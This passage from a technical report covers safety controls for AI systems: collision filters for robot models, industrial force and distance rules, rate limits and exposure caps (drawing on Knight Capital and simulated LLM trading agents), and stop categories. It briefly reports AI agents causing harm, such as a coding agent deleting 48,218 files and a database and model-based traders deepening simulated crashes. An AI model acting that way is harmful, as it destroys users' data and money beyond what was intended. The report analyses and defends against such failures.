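Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, avoid the slow naming step by reading the robot model's *attention*, the weights it places on different parts of the image. They found that one small component of π0.5 consistently puts most weight on the object the robot is about to reach for. Their filter exempts that object, treats everything else as an obstacle, and updates all the positions 20 times a second. In simulated tests with an obstacle that moved for 1.5 seconds, the robot collided in 27% of runs with their filter and 71% with a simpler one that located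 the obstacle only once. (The paper's headline reduction of 43% is this gap in percentage points.) With stationary obstacles, their filter did slightly worse than the simpler one, which had exact positions from the simulator.

Both these filters protect only the hand, but a robot reaching for a dish can also knock over a glass with its forearm. Agarwal's filter therefore places five ellipsoids along the gripper, wrist and forearm. It follows the obstacle by tracking patches of pixels between video frames. With stationary obstacles, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the hand cut collisions from 31% to 25%.

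*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. The filter maps all the occupied space around the robot, so it doesn't have to pick out one obstacle. Leaving the held object unprotected raised collisions from 9% to 23%.

| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions, without and with filter | Safe success, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
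| Hu and colleagues, rerun by Agarwal | Stationary | 83%, 31% | 15%, 50% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Stationary | 77%, 9% | 18%, 52% |
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76%, 27% | 21%, 56% |
| Agarwal | Moving and stationary | 66%, 27% | 29%, 50% |

The rows can't be read as a ranking, because the tests moved the obstacles and counted collisions differently. Agarwal counts a run as a collision if the obstacle shifts by more than a millimetre. If only recorded contact between robot and obstacle counts, his filter cut collisions from 54% to 13%.

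All four filters prevent most collisions, but robots using them still complete only about half their tasks safely. Wilkinson and colleagues also tested Hu's filter under their own conditions, where it had three times as many collisions as theirs but about the same rate of safe success (54% against 52%). The extra protection from Wilkinson's filter mostly turned collisions into unfinished tasks, which is worthwhile if the obstacle is a child's hand but not if it is an empty milk carton.

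Developers can also try to train the model itself to avoid collisions. For LIBERO-Safety, Cui and colleagues trained eight models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and tested them in simulation without a filter. The best, π0.5, collided in only 2.7% of runs among familiar tabletop obstacles, and in 6.3% when the objects were rearranged. When it had to work around a human hand holding an unfamiliar object, it collided in 10% of runs. Increasing the number of demonstrations tenfold had lowered that rate only from 12.7% to 10%.

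These rates are much lower than the filtered rates in the table, but the tasks differ and SafeLIBERO's robots had no training with obstacles. Training also sets no limit on what the robot may do in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. π0.5 finished 58% of the familiar tabletop tasks, so about four runs in ten failed without a collision. In some of these runs, the arm hesitated or swung back and forth until time ran out.

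### Tests on real arms

Evidence from real robots is thinner. Hu and colleagues tried their filter on a real arm in two tasks, but they present the results as video, without success or collision rates. Wilkinson and colleagues show an arm putting a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly get in its way. They also give no rates, and their demonstration relied on two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, more than a household robot is likely to have around it.

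Agarwal reports counts for a small tabletop arm on four tasks, with four runs per task in each condition. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It finished the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without. This is convincing evidence that the filter reduced collisions, but the rate is imprecise, because 3 collisions in 16 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 46%.

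*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest real-robot comparison. A Franka research arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle across the direct path every time. The standard models hit the obstacle in every run without a filter, but the arm had no collisions in 240 runs with one under familiar conditions. If those runs were independent, the true collision rate is probably below about 1.3%, at least for one stationary obstacle that the cameras can see.

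But the filter nearly stopped one model, π0.5, from completing either task. Without the filter, π0.5 put the sponge in the basket in 30% of runs and closed the drawer in 45%, hitting the obstacle on the way. With the filter, it completed each task in 5% of runs, or one run in 20.

### Why a correction can make the robot fail

Suppose a person carried the sponge straight to the basket, low over the table, in every demonstration. Now a box is in the way. The model commands the same low, straight movement, and the filter changes it so that the arm rises or moves aside. The arm is now somewhere it never went in training, and its wrist camera shows the basket from an unfamiliar angle.

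The model's next command is therefore less reliable. It may send the arm back towards the box, and then the filter has to correct it again. Each correction can take the arm further from anything in the demonstrations. The filter checks only whether the next movement is safe, so it can't guide the arm to the basket. As a result, the arm may hover beside the box without touching it until time runs out.

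Hu and colleagues had noticed the same problem in simulation, where their filter lifted the arm to heights rare in the training data and the model then behaved erratically. Huang and colleagues tried to fix it by changing the demonstrations. They kept the number the same, with 50 standard demonstrations plus 150 more for each task, but varied the paths in the additional 150. In one version, people moved the arm along curved routes or swung it left or right with nothing in the way. In the other, they moved it over and around an obstacle blocking the path.

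| Model and task | No filter, standard demonstrations | Filter, standard demonstrations | Filter, varied paths | Filter, paths around obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The table gives the share of runs in which the arm finished the task. Every successful run with a filter was collision-free, while every successful run without one had at least one collision. How much the filter lowered the success rate depended on the model. GR00T N1.5 even did slightly better on the sponge task with the filter. Varied demonstrations helped both models on both tasks.

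The argument for varied demonstrations can be put mathematically. Let $p_0$ describe how often the robot is in each state in the standard demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the same for the varied ones, and $p_S$ the same when the robot runs with the filter. The difference between two such distributions is

$$\text{TV}(q, r) = \int |q(s) - r(s)|\,ds,$$

which is 0 if they match and 2 if they don't overlap at all. If a share $\beta$ of the training data is varied, the combined data has the distribution $p' = (1-\beta)p_0 + \beta p_\nu$, and by the triangle inequality

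$$\text{TV}(p', p_S) \le (1-\beta)\,\text{TV}(p_0, p_S) + \beta\,\text{TV}(p_\nu, p_S).$$

So if the varied demonstrations are closer than the standard ones to what happens under the filter, adding them brings the training data closer too. Here $\beta$ is 150/200, or 0.75. If the standard data were 1.6 away and the varied data 0.8 away, the mixture would be at most 1.0 away.

The inequality is sound, but it treats $p_S$ as fixed, whereas a retrained model moves differently, so the filter will push it into different states. Closer training data also doesn't guarantee success. The experiments are better evidence for the remedy. With 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still completed at least half of its sponge runs, compared with 5% with standard data. With obstacles of new sizes, types and positions, both kinds of varied data outperformed standard data by at least 20 percentage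 points.

Retraining π0.5 on varied demonstrations did not remove the need for the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off for the sponge task, the retrained model collided with familiar obstacles in 20% to 35% of runs and with unfamiliar ones in 50% to 65%.

A filter can also keep the robot in familiar states by changing its speed but not its path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, had an arm sort blocks while a person reached into the same area. Their filter slowed or stopped the arm along its planned path whenever it might reach the person. The arm completed 80% of 30 runs with this filter, compared with 43% with a barrier filter that pushed it aside. Braking works well if the person soon moves away, but an arm that can only slow down or stop can't get past a box that stays in its path.

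Two other remedies have results only from simulation. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, add a suggested route around the obstacle and back to the original path. This raised safe success overall only from 47.2% to 49.7%, but lowered it in one of the four task groups. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the barrier condition into the process that generates movements, and reports 82.8% collision avoidance and 81.6% task success.

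A designer should therefore test the filter and the model together, and measure unfinished tasks as well as collisions. Owners will be tempted to switch off a filter that makes the robot leave the sponge on the table 19 times out of 20, just as pilots would have switched off a ground-avoidance system that interrupted them needlessly.

### Failures that a collision filter misses

A filter cannot protect against an obstacle missing from its map. Hu and colleagues attribute their remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, in which the software named the wrong obstacle, misplaced it, or discarded so many of its measured points that the ellipsoid was too small. In 6 of Agarwal's 624 runs in one test, the filter guarded an object other than the dangerous one. These six failures did not visibly change the average collision rate, so a designer has to look at individual runs to find them.

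The robot itself can also change in ways the filter doesn't track. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter treats a held object as fixed in the gripper, so a frying pan that swings round in the robot's grasp can hit something the filter had calculated to be out of reach.

Cui and colleagues found that models often made steady, collision-free movements towards the wrong object, especially when several objects looked alike. A robot could fetch the wrong one of two similar medicine bottles without breaking any distance limit. The attention-based filter would not prevent this, because it exempts whichever object the model is heading for, even if that is the wrong bottle.

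A robot can also carry out some harmful instructions without colliding with anything. Cui and colleagues tested whether two models built for high-level reasoning about a robot's surroundings would refuse dangerous requests. Neither model refused more than 36% of the subtlest ones.

Many household jobs, such as wiping a table, closing a drawer or handing someone a cup, require contact. Agarwal limits his filter to objects the robot should never touch. Wilkinson and colleagues delete the area around the target from the map so that the robot's hand can reach the target. If a child is holding the target, such as a banana, this presumably deletes the child's fingers too. Exempting the target also means nothing limits how hard the robot presses on it.

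Finally, the filter may find no permitted command. In that case, Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop, while Agarwal's carries out the model's original command and records the event, which is acceptable in a laboratory but would be a dangerous default in a home.

### Distance and force rules in factories

Industrial robots have worked near people for years under rules that don't depend on understanding the task. The main ones come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the general safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated most of the specification's content.

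*Speed and separation monitoring* requires the robot to stop before a person can reach it. With constant speeds, the minimum distance between them is

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

The person approaches at speed $v_h$ during the time the system takes to react, $T_r$, and then stop, $T_s$. The robot moves at $v_r$ until it reacts and then covers its braking distance, $B$. The last three terms allow for how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the calculation has to use 1.6 m/s for $v_h$, a brisk walk.

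Take the hypothetical arm from earlier, which moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². If its sensors and controller react in 0.1 seconds and the last three terms add up to 20 centimetres, the distance is

$$1.6 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.06 + 0.2 \approx 0.87 \text{ m}.$$

If a human supervisor had to react instead and took 2.4 seconds, the average for drivers without an alert, the distance would be 5.7 metres, longer than most kitchens.

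*Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure. ISO/TS 15066 gives limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body. Römer and colleagues limit the robot's kinetic energy, $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$, for the same purpose. Their limit depends on where the robot might hit someone and whether it could trap them. The last column applies their limits to an arm with an effective moving mass of 2 kilograms.

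| Possible contact | Energy limit | Highest speed at 2 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Free hand | 0.265 J | 51 cm/s |
| Hand trapped against a surface | 0.014 J | 12 cm/s |
| Eye | 0.001 J | 3 cm/s |

These limits suit jobs that a pure distance rule would forbid. Under them, Römer's arm took blocks from a person's moving hand in 80% to 97% of runs, depending on the model. It also put a fork into the mouth of a printed face in 63% of runs, the same rate as without the filter, and never exceeded the energy limit.

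### What a home changes

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and excludes consumer products, so a household robot would be outside its scope even if it met the standard's limits. The exclusion makes sense because a family can't maintain the factory conditions that the rules rely on.

In a factory, someone assesses one job with a known tool, load and layout, and reassesses it if any of these change. A general-purpose robot might pick up a sponge and, a minute later, a bread knife. Römer and colleagues note that how much impact energy is safe depends on whether the part that hits someone is sharp or blunt, so a speed that was safe with the sponge may not be safe with the knife. Limits on contact force also don't cover serious burns from boiling soup, which a robot can spill on someone without touching them.

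Factory rules also assume that the people nearby are adult workers who know the robot is there. A child running at 3 m/s would raise the distance in the example from 0.87 to about 1.36 metres. A crawling toddler's head is also at a height where the robot might be programmed to allow for only a shin, which can take a harder knock than a head.

Keeping people at a distance is practical if the robot has its own work area. In a narrow kitchen, someone is nearly always within a metre, and a robot that stopped whenever a person was that close would get little done. Force limits would let it keep working, but at the speed allowed where it could trap someone's hand, it would take more than eight seconds to move a plate one metre. Stopping is also simpler for an arm bolted to the floor than for a walking robot, which may fall (see "Stopping, pausing and taking over safely").

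Industrial rules also require sensors and stopping circuits to meet reliability standards. The filters in this section depend on learned object detectors, which have no comparable rating, and on cameras that the robot's own arm can block. Römer and colleagues' safety proof assumes that any error in a person's measured position stays within a known bound. That bound doesn't cover cases where the detector fails to recognize a person at all, such as when it mistakes a toddler under a blanket for a pile of laundry.

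## Limiting rate and total exposure, with the evidence from trading

A designer can also limit how many actions the system takes in a given time and how much it has at stake at any moment. These limits work by counting, so they don't need a detector that can distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones. They still apply during an unforeseen fault, although they can't separate good actions from bad ones.

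The best evidence about them comes from stock markets, where regulators have investigated expensive failures of automated trading and published what they found.

### How a token bucket limits the pace

A common way to enforce a rate limit is a *token bucket*. The tokens here are permits, unrelated to the tokens that language models produce. The bucket starts full with $B$ tokens, and each action uses one up. New tokens arrive at a rate of $r$ per second until the bucket is full again. When it is empty, the system must wait for a token or abandon the action. However fast the system tries to act, the number of actions in any $t$ seconds is at most

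$$B + rt.$$

Suppose the order router from the harm calculation has 20 tokens and a refill of 5 a second. If a supervisor needs eight seconds to stop it, the router can send at most 20 + (5 × 8) = 60 orders in that time. At $5,000 each, those orders are worth $300,000. Without the limit, the router sent $40 million of orders in the same eight seconds.

The capacity sets the largest burst the system can produce, and the refill rate sets the pace it can keep up. With these settings, the 2,500 child orders of the earlier parent order would take a little over eight minutes, well within its hour. But a hundred orders that would normally go out together would take 16 seconds, and prices may move in that time.

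A designer can also work backwards from the harm that the operator will accept. If each action can do harm $c$, stopping the system takes $t$ seconds in all, and the most the operator will accept is $D_{\max}$, the settings must satisfy

$$B + rt \le \frac{D_{\max}}{c}.$$

A firm that will accept $100,000 of unwanted orders at $5,000 each can allow 20 of them. A token bucket that holds four tokens and refills at two per second would keep to that limit over eight seconds, and the parent order would then take about 21 minutes.

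Simpler counters can allow larger bursts than their limits suggest. Under a limit of 60 orders per clock minute, a program can send 60 at the end of one minute and 60 at the start of the next, for a total of 120 within two seconds. A bucket that holds 60 tokens and refills at one per second would allow 62 in that time.

The designer also has to decide what happens to actions over the limit. If the router queues 1,000 surplus orders and someone presses stop, the limiter will keep releasing them for more than three minutes unless the stop also empties the queue. Cancelling an order should not need a token, since a supervisor may have to cancel hundreds at once. On a walking robot, the limit has to exclude balance commands and apply to something more consequential, such as how many objects the robot picks up in a minute.

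### What a rate limit lets through

A rate limit gives someone time to step in, but it is of little use if nobody does. With the first settings, the router can send 18,020 orders in an hour, worth about $90 million. Slower harm may never trigger the limit. An agent that issues one wrong refund a minute will issue 1,440 in a day without running out of tokens.

A bucket also treats a large action like a small one. The request that deleted PocketOS's database would have used a single token. The designer can instead make larger actions use more tokens, for example one token for every $5,000 of an order's value. An order for more than $100,000 could then never go out, because the bucket holds only 20 tokens. This works for trades because the program can read their value, but the length of a deletion request doesn't show how much it will delete.

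Separate limits add up when many agents act together. If 400 agents each have a bucket like the router's, they can send 24,000 orders worth $120 million in eight seconds. A firm can make its own agents share one bucket, but it can't control other firms' agents.

### Capping what is at stake

An *exposure cap* limits the total amount at stake at any moment, however slowly the system built it up. For a trading program, the check before each order is

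$$\sum_i |p_i| + \sum_j o_j + o_{\text{new}} \le E_{\max},$$

where $p_i$ is the value of the position in each stock, $o_j$ is the value of each order that the firm has sent but nobody has yet accepted, and $o_{\text{new}}$ is the value of the order about to leave. If the total would exceed the cap $E_{\max}$, the software rejects the new order.

The sum should include outstanding orders because they can turn into positions at any moment. Suppose the cap is $2 million, and the firm holds shares worth $1.5 million and has outstanding orders for $400,000. The software would reject another order for $200,000. A check that counted only the shares held would accept that order, and any number of similar orders sent before the first ones filled.

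The vertical bars in the formula mean that opposite positions don't cancel out. A firm is *long* when it owns shares and *short* when it has sold shares it doesn't own. A short position loses money if the price rises, so a firm that is long in one company and short in another can lose on both.

If a position can lose at most a fraction $f$ of its value before the firm closes it, the exposure cap limits the loss on open positions to at most $fE_{\max}$. Slower intervention raises this limit only by raising $f$, because prices have longer to move before someone closes the position. With a rate limit alone, exposure also keeps growing until someone intervenes.

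A program can still lose money steadily without exceeding its exposure cap. If it buys and resells $2 million of shares every second and loses 0.1% each time, it loses $7.2 million in an hour. A separate limit on cumulative losses would catch this.

Exposure caps can also count things other than money. A company could limit a coding agent to 100 file deletions that no person has reviewed. The agent that deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds would have reached that cap in about a fifth of a second. A family could limit its household robot to carrying half a litre of hot liquid at a time.

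### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its order router. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

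The router had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's activation flag. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

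When the market opened on August 1, orders with that flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without the counting step, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. The router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million executions, or completed trades, in about 45 minutes, which is nearly 19,000 for each customer order. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of single orders would not have caught them.

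Knight had several controls that might have limited the damage:

| Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| 97 automated emails before the market opened, naming the router and a Power Peg error | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them |
| A monitor that displayed the firm's positions | It relied on people watching, gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when volume was high |
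| A $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted shares | No software enforced it |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They left out outstanding orders |
| A limit on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened |

The emails began at about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened. That was ample time to intervene under the time test, but no one treated the emails as a sign of trouble.

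Senior staff quickly noticed a large position building up when trading opened, but the account combined positions from several sources, so they couldn't tell where this one came from. Understanding the problem and deciding what to do took much longer. The firm had no procedure for such an incident, and the router kept trading while the technology team looked for the fault.

While trying to fix the problem, the team made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Further customer orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is a reasonable response to many software faults, but here it relied on a wrong diagnosis. Disconnecting the router would not have required a diagnosis. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, which is discussed in "Stopping, pausing and taking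 over safely".

The $2 million limit applied to the gross position, which adds long and short positions together. After 2,700 seconds, Knight was about $3.5 billion long in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion short in 74 others, a gross position of $6.65 billion. The gross position grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, and at that rate would have reached the limit in about 0.8 seconds.

The actual time may have been longer, because the position may not have grown at a constant rate. An automatic block might also have let through orders already on their way. But even if the block had not stopped the router until the position reached $20 million, a loss of about 7%, the same proportion as Knight's, would have been $1.4 million. A limit on the net position would have acted more slowly than one on the gross position. Knight's long and short positions differed by only $350 million, so at the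 average rate a $2 million net limit would have taken about 15 seconds to stop the router.

The SEC criticised Knight for lacking a more direct control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

Knight also had a warning the year before, in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but didn't examine whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

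### What US and EU rules require before and after an order leaves

Knight's failure came about a year after brokers had to start complying with the market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), usually called Rule 15c3-5. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC's announcement (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The EU's main counterpart is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm.

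| Stage | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before an order leaves | Reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. Reject orders with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates | Block orders outside set prices or above a maximum value or volume. Limit the number of messages. Disable the trading system after a set number of repeated executions |
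| After an order leaves | Send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades | Monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. Assess exposure continuously. Check the firm's records against those of exchanges and brokers |

Both sets of rules place the main protection before an order is sent. At Knight, an alert would have been too slow to replace it. At the average rate, the firm would have built up about $12 million in the five seconds that RTS 6 allows for an alert, and about $32 million if a supervisor then took another eight seconds to stop the router. Only an automatic block could have kept the position near $2 million.

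The EU limit on repeated executions works like a token bucket that doesn't refill by itself. After a set number of executions, the trading system stays disabled until a designated member of staff re-enables it. This also limits harm that builds up too slowly to trigger an ordinary rate limit. At its average rate, Knight's router would have reached a limit of 1,000 repeated executions in under a second.

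RTS 6 also requires approval before a firm can send an order that its controls have blocked. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. Any such exception must be temporary and apply to a specific trade. The firm must also be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately in an emergency.

Neither set of rules gives a dollar figure for the exposure cap. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff say the threshold is a matter of reasonable business judgement, but that a broker should be prepared to show why it chose the figure and how the figure meaningfully limits exposure. They also say that if any electronic system helps to execute a trade, the broker must run automated checks beforehand. Manual checks are enough only for a purely manual trade, such as one a floor broker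 takes by telephone and writes on a paper ticket.

This flexibility lets a firm comply on paper with controls that don't work. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met Rule 15c3-5. It had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Anyone who assesses the limits on an AI system could make the same mistake.

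In February 2026 the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, published guidance for national supervisors because their practices had diverged in areas including pre-trade controls (ESMA, 2026). The guidance also touches on AI. The law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, notes that the guidance is not binding but advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

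### The Flash Crash and market-wide halts

A market can collapse even if every firm in it stays within its own limits. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour. Wang and Saxena (2026) recount in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that nearly a trillion dollars of value briefly disappeared. Liquidity, the ability to trade without moving the price much, fell as prices grew more volatile, so each further sale could push prices down more.

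Exchanges can respond with limits that apply to everyone. A *price limit* forbids trades beyond a certain price, and a *circuit breaker* halts all trading after a large enough fall. After the Flash Crash, US authorities added protections for single stocks, including Limit Up-Limit Down. In Wang and Saxena's simplified version, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that boundary for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

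Some evidence suggests that these limits calm a market. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated both measures and found them about equally good at preventing falls when they had the same price range and time window. The circuit breaker was preferable only for erroneous orders in a single stock, the case closest to Knight's. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that approaching a limit had a calming effect on trading within the day, especially when prices were falling.

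Market-wide halts have a worse record. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, because they can't sell during it. Economists call the resulting rush the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a market-wide halt. In the model, volatility rises sharply and trading increases as prices near the threshold, which makes the halt more likely. The paper's analysis of real market data supports the model. Investors as a whole could end up better or worse off with a halt in the model.

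Evidence from real crashes supports the same conclusion, although some of it is thin. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks that hit their upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards those limits was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of the circuit breaker's threshold. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts of January 4 and 7, 2016, failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

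These findings may differ because most of the evidence that limits calm trading concerns single stocks, while the magnet effect is clearest for market-wide halts. The reason for the fall probably matters too. A pause gives people time to find an erroneous order, but it doesn't change bad economic news. Chen made a similar point to MIT Sloan when he asked whether US exchanges needed to halt so often during a major economic shock.

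Designers of AI systems should therefore test what happens as a system approaches a limit, as well as when it reaches it. An agent that can see its remaining allowance might hurry to use it before a halt, although none of these studies tested AI agents.

### When AI agents sell together

Wang and Saxena tested language models and showed how small, slow agents can do damage together. They gave three models 108 market situations and recorded how often each model bought or sold. They then simulated hundreds of agents that traded with those frequencies. Each agent started with 300 shares worth $30,000, made one decision every four minutes, and placed one order for all its shares whenever it sold. A rate limit on each agent would have had to be extremely strict to prevent the damage.

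The researchers subjected this market to two shocks that involved no attacker. In one, a program sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes. In the other, it sold 220,000 in five minutes, to imitate the 2010 crash. The table shows the average maximum price drop when the agents behaved like the model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Market | Smaller sale | Crash on the scale of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
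| 400 agents, no controls | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, with a freeze on orders | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, with position and loss limits | 3.3% | 9.2% |

The freeze stops the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall in price. The other control caps each agent's position at 300 shares and stops it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Both work outside the language model, so its response time doesn't delay them. The loss limits apply to each agent separately, but they also protect the market because a falling price triggers them for many agents at about the same time.

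Limit Up-Limit Down helped less. In the larger crash, it paused trading twice per run on average, but the price still fell 12.9%. The agents' orders waited during each pause and went ahead afterwards, much as queued requests do behind a badly designed rate limiter.

The action a limit triggers also matters. Many traders use a *stop-loss*, which sells a position automatically when the price falls to a set level. When Wang and Saxena replaced the trading halt with a stop-loss, each round of sales lowered the price enough to trigger the next. In the larger crash, the price fell by more than half in all 150 runs, even with the freeze on the agents' other orders. An exposure cap for a group of agents should therefore block new risk without forcing all of them to sell at once.

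Having the DeepSeek agents decide every minute instead of every four minutes deepened the larger crash from 17.3% to 35.9%. With both controls, it shrank to 9.2%.

These percentages describe a simulated market with roughly the depth of a thinly traded stock, and the same number of agents would move a large company's shares far less. The effect also depended on the model. Agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash deepened the larger crash only to 10.8%, and those based on GPT-5.6 Luna had no effect because that model didn't trade on price changes alone. A drawback of the freeze is that it also interrupts agents when the market is calm. In an average calm hour, it interrupted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

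A mixture of models might seem safer, but only if they make different mistakes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the stock's true value, and compared what remained. If each agent's remaining behaviour has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between agents is $\rho$, the variance of the average over $N$ agents is

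$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2.$$

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second stays the same. In the experiment, the second term was about half the variance of a single model. With that much correlation, averaging over 400 agents would reduce the typical deviation only to about 69% of a single agent's, compared with 5% if the agents were independent. A firm that assumed independence when setting its total exposure cap would badly underestimate the risk.

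Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, though this result rests on only 21 pairs. Acting alike can also be useful. In the team's simulated market, prices tracked true value better as language models replaced random traders. But when all the models read commentary that wrongly called the stock overvalued, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. A limit on buying could therefore slow either a helpful correction or a harmful rush.

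### How far AI agents trade today

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised this danger in *Agents of change*, a speech on June 30, 2026. She warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers. In her view, regulators now have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. She also doubted that keeping a human in the loop for every agent action would be realistic.

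She wants to explore safeguards such as circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research and didn't say what would trigger them or who would control them. The evidence on circuit breakers suggests that the trigger would have to be chosen carefully, because traders who expected a halt might rush to sell before it began.

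A switch that stopped only AI agents would let everyone else keep trading, but someone would have to know which orders came from agents. RTS 6 already requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm behind each order. *Project Logos* (2026) describes ongoing work by the Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to study how agents might herd, using a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios.

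Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. Professional traders apparently think a larger role is some way off. St. Clair reported in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (November 2026) that they expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. These accounts concern AI agents, not ordinary trading algorithms, which have been sending orders by themselves for years.

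Private investors have moved faster. The US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents in May 2026 and announced in September that over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for them (Robinhood, 2026). It also launched built-in agents. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that these will be available to millions of users, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

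*睡着觉也能炒股？* (卜淑情), a Chinese-language account of the launch, reports that agents perform nearly 30 million operations a day on the platform. That is about 200 for each of the 150,000 accounts, but the figure doesn't show how many of the operations are trades. An agent can use only the money in its own separate account, and customers can limit the size of each trade. By default, the customer must also approve every trade.

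That default is an approval gate, which suits someone who asks an agent to buy $200 of Ford shares. But Robinhood also plans to let agents run strategies overnight, when sleeping customers can't approve trades. The amount of money in the separate account and the limit on each trade would then have to protect them.

Those limits protect each customer but don't cap what all the agents do together. If the 150,000 accounts held $1,000 each, they would hold $150 million in total, compared with $12 million for the 400 agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation. Robinhood's customers presumably spread their money over many stocks and strategies, which makes a joint sale less likely, but a limit on each account wouldn't prevent one.

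## Stopping, pausing and taking over safely

Limits keep the damage down while a system misbehaves, but someone still has to bring it to a stop. A supervisor may have four escape hatches, which leave the system in different conditions:

| Escape hatch | Household robot carrying soup | Order router |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Goes limp or locks its joints, and may fall | Sends nothing more, but orders already at the exchange stay open |
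| Controlled stop | Puts the pan down, sits, then switches off | Cancels its open orders, then disconnects |
| Pause | Stands still with the pan level, ready to carry on | Holds back new orders until someone resumes it |
| Handover | Moves as a person directs | Leaves a trader to finish the parent order |

Machinery engineers already distinguish the first three. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories by what happens to the power:

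- *Category 0* cuts power to the motors immediately. Friction, gravity and any mechanical brakes then determine how the machine comes to rest.
- *Category 1* keeps the power on while the machine slows down under control, then cuts it.
- *Category 2* also stops the machine under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, both of which cut the power, because a machine that still has power could start moving again if its controller fails. A pause is usually a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, so pausing a machine doesn't by itself make it safe to reach inside.

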